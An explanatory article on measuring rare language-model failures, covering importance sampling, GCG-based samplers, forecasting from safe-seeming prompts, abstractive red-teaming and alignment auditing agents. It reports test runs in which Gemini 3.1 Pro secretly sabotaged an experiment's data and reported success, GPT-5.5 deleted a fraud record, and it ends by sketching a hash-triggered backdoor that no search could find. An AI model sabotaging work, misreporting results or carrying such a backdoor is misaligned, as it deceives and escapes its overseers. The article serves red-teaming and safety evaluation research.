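A red team that wants to know how often a model fails in ordinary use could sample prompts from ordinary users, but if failures are rare enough it will never see one. Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution, q, that favors failures, and then corrects for having done so:

`P(failure) = average over x drawn from q of [F(x)·p(x)/q(x)]`

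Here p(x) is the probability that an ordinary user writes prompt x, and F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a search samples 1,000 prompts and finds two that make a model fail. One is a nonsense string, and the other is a plain question with an odd misspelling.

| Prompt | p | q | Draws | Weight p/q | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
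| Nonsense string | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.5 | 500 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Misspelled question | 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Prompts that cause no failure | Nearly 1 | 0.49 | 490 | – | 0 |

The model fails on 51 percent of prompts from the search, but its estimated failure rate in ordinary use is 1 in 10 million. In a billion ordinary prompts, the misspelled question would cause about 100 failures, and the nonsense string would almost certainly cause none.

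The estimate is right on average only if q can produce every failing prompt that users might write. If the search could never produce the misspelled question, the estimate would be 10⁻³⁰. If q gave the question a probability of 0.0001, about 90 percent of runs would miss it and give an estimate near zero. A run that drew it once would overestimate the failure rate by a factor of ten.

An ordinary GCG run returns a prompt without the probability q(x) of having found it, so nobody can compute the weight. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, turned GCG into a sampler with a known target distribution:

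`q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(M(x)/T)`

M(x) is the model's raw score for a chosen output token, and T is a temperature. The distribution q is the reweighted distribution from the first section with β = 1/T. The sampler changes one token at a time. It uses the gradient and p to propose a replacement, then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the prompts follow q in the long run.

Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight artificial input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token is independent of the others. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They limited each estimation method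 to about 65,000 runs of the model.

The loss for an estimate e of a true probability p is `p/e − ln(p/e) − 1`. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target token's score relative to the top score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
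| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens treated as independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, adapted from GCG | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the version adapted from GCG had the advantage in larger models, where tokens interact more. But the best average losses are about as bad as if every estimate were ten times too high. Even these losses are optimistic, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have those probabilities. The adjustment was needed because the searches often found no working input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite.

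Recombining activations avoids this failure because it doesn't need a working input. The program records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and counts how often a part from one input combined with a part from another would produce the target. 65,536 inputs give about 4.3 billion combinations. However, uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates the probability of the rarest events. Their own method repeatedly keeps the activations closest to producing the target and varies copies of them. If it keeps half in each of 20 rounds, for example, the estimate is ½²⁰, or about 1 in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, this method was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized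 much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to overestimate.

The main obstacle with real prompts is p, because nobody can write down the exact probability of everything users might type, as Wu and Hilton could for their inputs. The calculation is easier for a model's responses to a fixed prompt, since the model assigns each response a probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make harmful responses more common, samples from the altered model, and reweights the samples to match the original model's probabilities.

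### Forecasting failures from prompts that seem safe

Another approach is to sample prompts without optimizing them and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. This can be above zero even if the model has refused every time someone tried the prompt. They then estimated the largest elicitation probability among many more prompts.

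Their forecast uses the score

`ψ = −ln(−ln p)`

where p is the elicitation probability. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given ψ falls roughly in a straight line, as extreme value theory predicts for many distributions. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test set and extended it. In effect, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. With invented numbers and a factor of two:

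| Prompts | −ln p of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large errors must involve tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02.

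The direction of an error also matters, because underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence. The method underestimated it 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. For example, if each of 500,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of getting at least one is about 99 percent. A search for one strong prompt could miss this risk.

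These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test set. The researchers did not test what happens when users change what they ask or attackers adapt. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, far less than the gap between a test set and billions of real prompts.

### Searching among realistic prompts

A search can also favor prompts that resemble what people write. In 2025, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used reinforcement learning to train language models to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behavior. The accompanying measure, the propensity bound (PRBO), is a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet a criterion written in ordinary language, according to Transluce's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. A high bound is good evidence that the behavior is common in the tested setting, but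 a low bound doesn't show that it is rare, because the search may have missed most of the ways the behavior can occur. The method also needs access to the target model's internals, according to *Chunky Post-Training* (2026).

The model that writes the prompts brings a prior with it, much as image generators do in feature visualization. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* makes this explicit by training a model to approximate

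`P(x | b) ∝ p(x)·P(b | x)`

where b is the behavior and x a prompt. This is the first section's distribution with s = ln P(b | x) and β = 1. Suppose one prompt has a p of 10⁻⁴ and causes the behavior 1 percent of the time, while another has a p of 10⁻⁹ and always causes it. The formula favors the common prompt by 1,000 to 1. A search that maximizes only P(b | x) picks the rare one, even if a language model wrote both and both are easy to read. Like the fluency penalty in feature searches, realism in this sense says nothing about how many people would ask the question.

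Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for categories of prompts instead of single prompts. One category consists of commands to list funny names for women's courses, which Claude Sonnet 4 answered with sexist stereotypes. It is easier to estimate the probability of failure from a category than from a single prompt. If a category makes up 1 in 100,000 of a company's prompts and the model fails on 30 percent of them, the model will fail on at least three per million prompts overall.

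The researchers trained one model to propose categories and another to write prompts within them, using 1.4 million public user queries. They applied reinforcement learning only to the first model, so the prompts within a category stay natural. In a search that used about 100,000 queries to Llama 3.1 8B, the best category for eliciting statements favoring AI supremacy had an average severity score of 11.7, compared with 2.9 for the best of many random categories. These scores come from a trained reward model and are not failure rates.

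The search rewards severe violations regardless of how common the category is, so it can still drift toward unusual combinations of conditions. The category that made Llama predict AI domination combined four conditions, including that the prompt was in Chinese and asked about a time hundreds or thousands of years ahead. If each condition held independently for 5 percent of prompts, about 6 prompts in a million would meet all four, which is rare but far more common than any particular nonsense string.

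The public queries may also differ from what a company's customers ask. Rahn and colleagues used only the first message of each conversation, so they could not find failures that develop over a long exchange. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes two ways to find out how likely a failing context is: measuring behavior on real user data, or building realistic simulators of users. A simulator makes it easy to compare models, but if it generates some kind of request ten times as often as real users do, it will overstate the frequency of the resulting failures tenfold.

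The same difficulty affects tests of AI agents, where the search is over whole scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI lab in which a model ran experiments. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro zeroed out data that a training run needed and reported a successful run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run.

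Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a ranking, because they adjusted the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have made other models fail. The sample is also small, so a model with no secret interference in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16 percent in this scenario, by the standard interval the researchers used for their charts. The runs don't establish how often real users would create a similar situation, or whether a model behaves the same way outside a test. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It interfered secretly in seven of those and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to settle whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

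### Looking for the cause

A readable prompt can be as hard to explain as a nonsense one. Chowdhury and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about sacrificing one person in a lifeboat. The prompt contains nothing obviously Russian, and the researchers do not know why this happens. They suggest varying parts of the prompt, tracing the behavior to training data, and examining the model's internals.

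Comparing similar runs can rule out some explanations. In a fraud scenario simulated by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 deleted the record of a suspicious payment when the user asked it to. In another run of the same scenario, it identified the deception and refused to send investors a misleading notice. The model can recognize the problem in this setting, so a simple lack of ability is a poor explanation for the deletion. The comparison doesn't show why the runs differed. The model's written reasoning might help, but Lynch and colleagues treat it cautiously because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

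When researchers plant the cause of a model's behavior, they can check an investigator's answer against it, as they can with planted triggers. In 2025, Marks and colleagues created an auditing game in which investigators look for a hidden goal that a model was trained to have. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that plays this game by chatting with the model, analyzing data and using interpretability tools. The agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent.

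*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the agent using interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that a model recommends bottled water too often, then confirming it with ordinary prompts. An optimizer would have needed someone to specify bottled water as the target first. Confirming the habit still doesn't show which goal produces it, since several goals could lead to the same advice. The success rates above also come from agents that had all the tools at once, so they don't show how much the prompts, the data and the internals each contributed.

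### When one working prompt is enough

Security researchers have good reason to study optimized prompts, even unnatural ones, because an attacker can choose a prompt that ordinary users would almost never write. In the importance sampling example, the nonsense string had a probability of 10⁻³⁰. If someone published it and 1 prompt in 1,000 then contained it, a billion prompts would include a million failures. Wu and Hilton say a main reason to study rare outputs is that an adversary can make a rare input common.

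For deliberate misuse, a single failing input can be enough to justify a fix. The danger depends on how hard the input is to find and what the attacker gains. A search that needs the model's weights directly threatens open models, but it threatens closed models only if the prompts it finds also work on them, as some nonsense prompts do. An attacker may also succeed without an optimizer, by repeating a prompt that usually fails. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

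For the same reason, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use cause no failure, the failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. A failed search gives no such bound, because its prompts are not a random sample of what an attacker might try. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can search the wrong kind of input or get stuck before reaching the best input. Wu and Hilton note that training a model on the failures one search finds generally protects it poorly against other search methods.

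In some cases no search could succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, although estimating the code's probability is easy. Someone could choose a prompt, store its hash, and train a model to misbehave whenever a prompt's hash matches the stored one. They would then have a working attack that no red team could find by searching.
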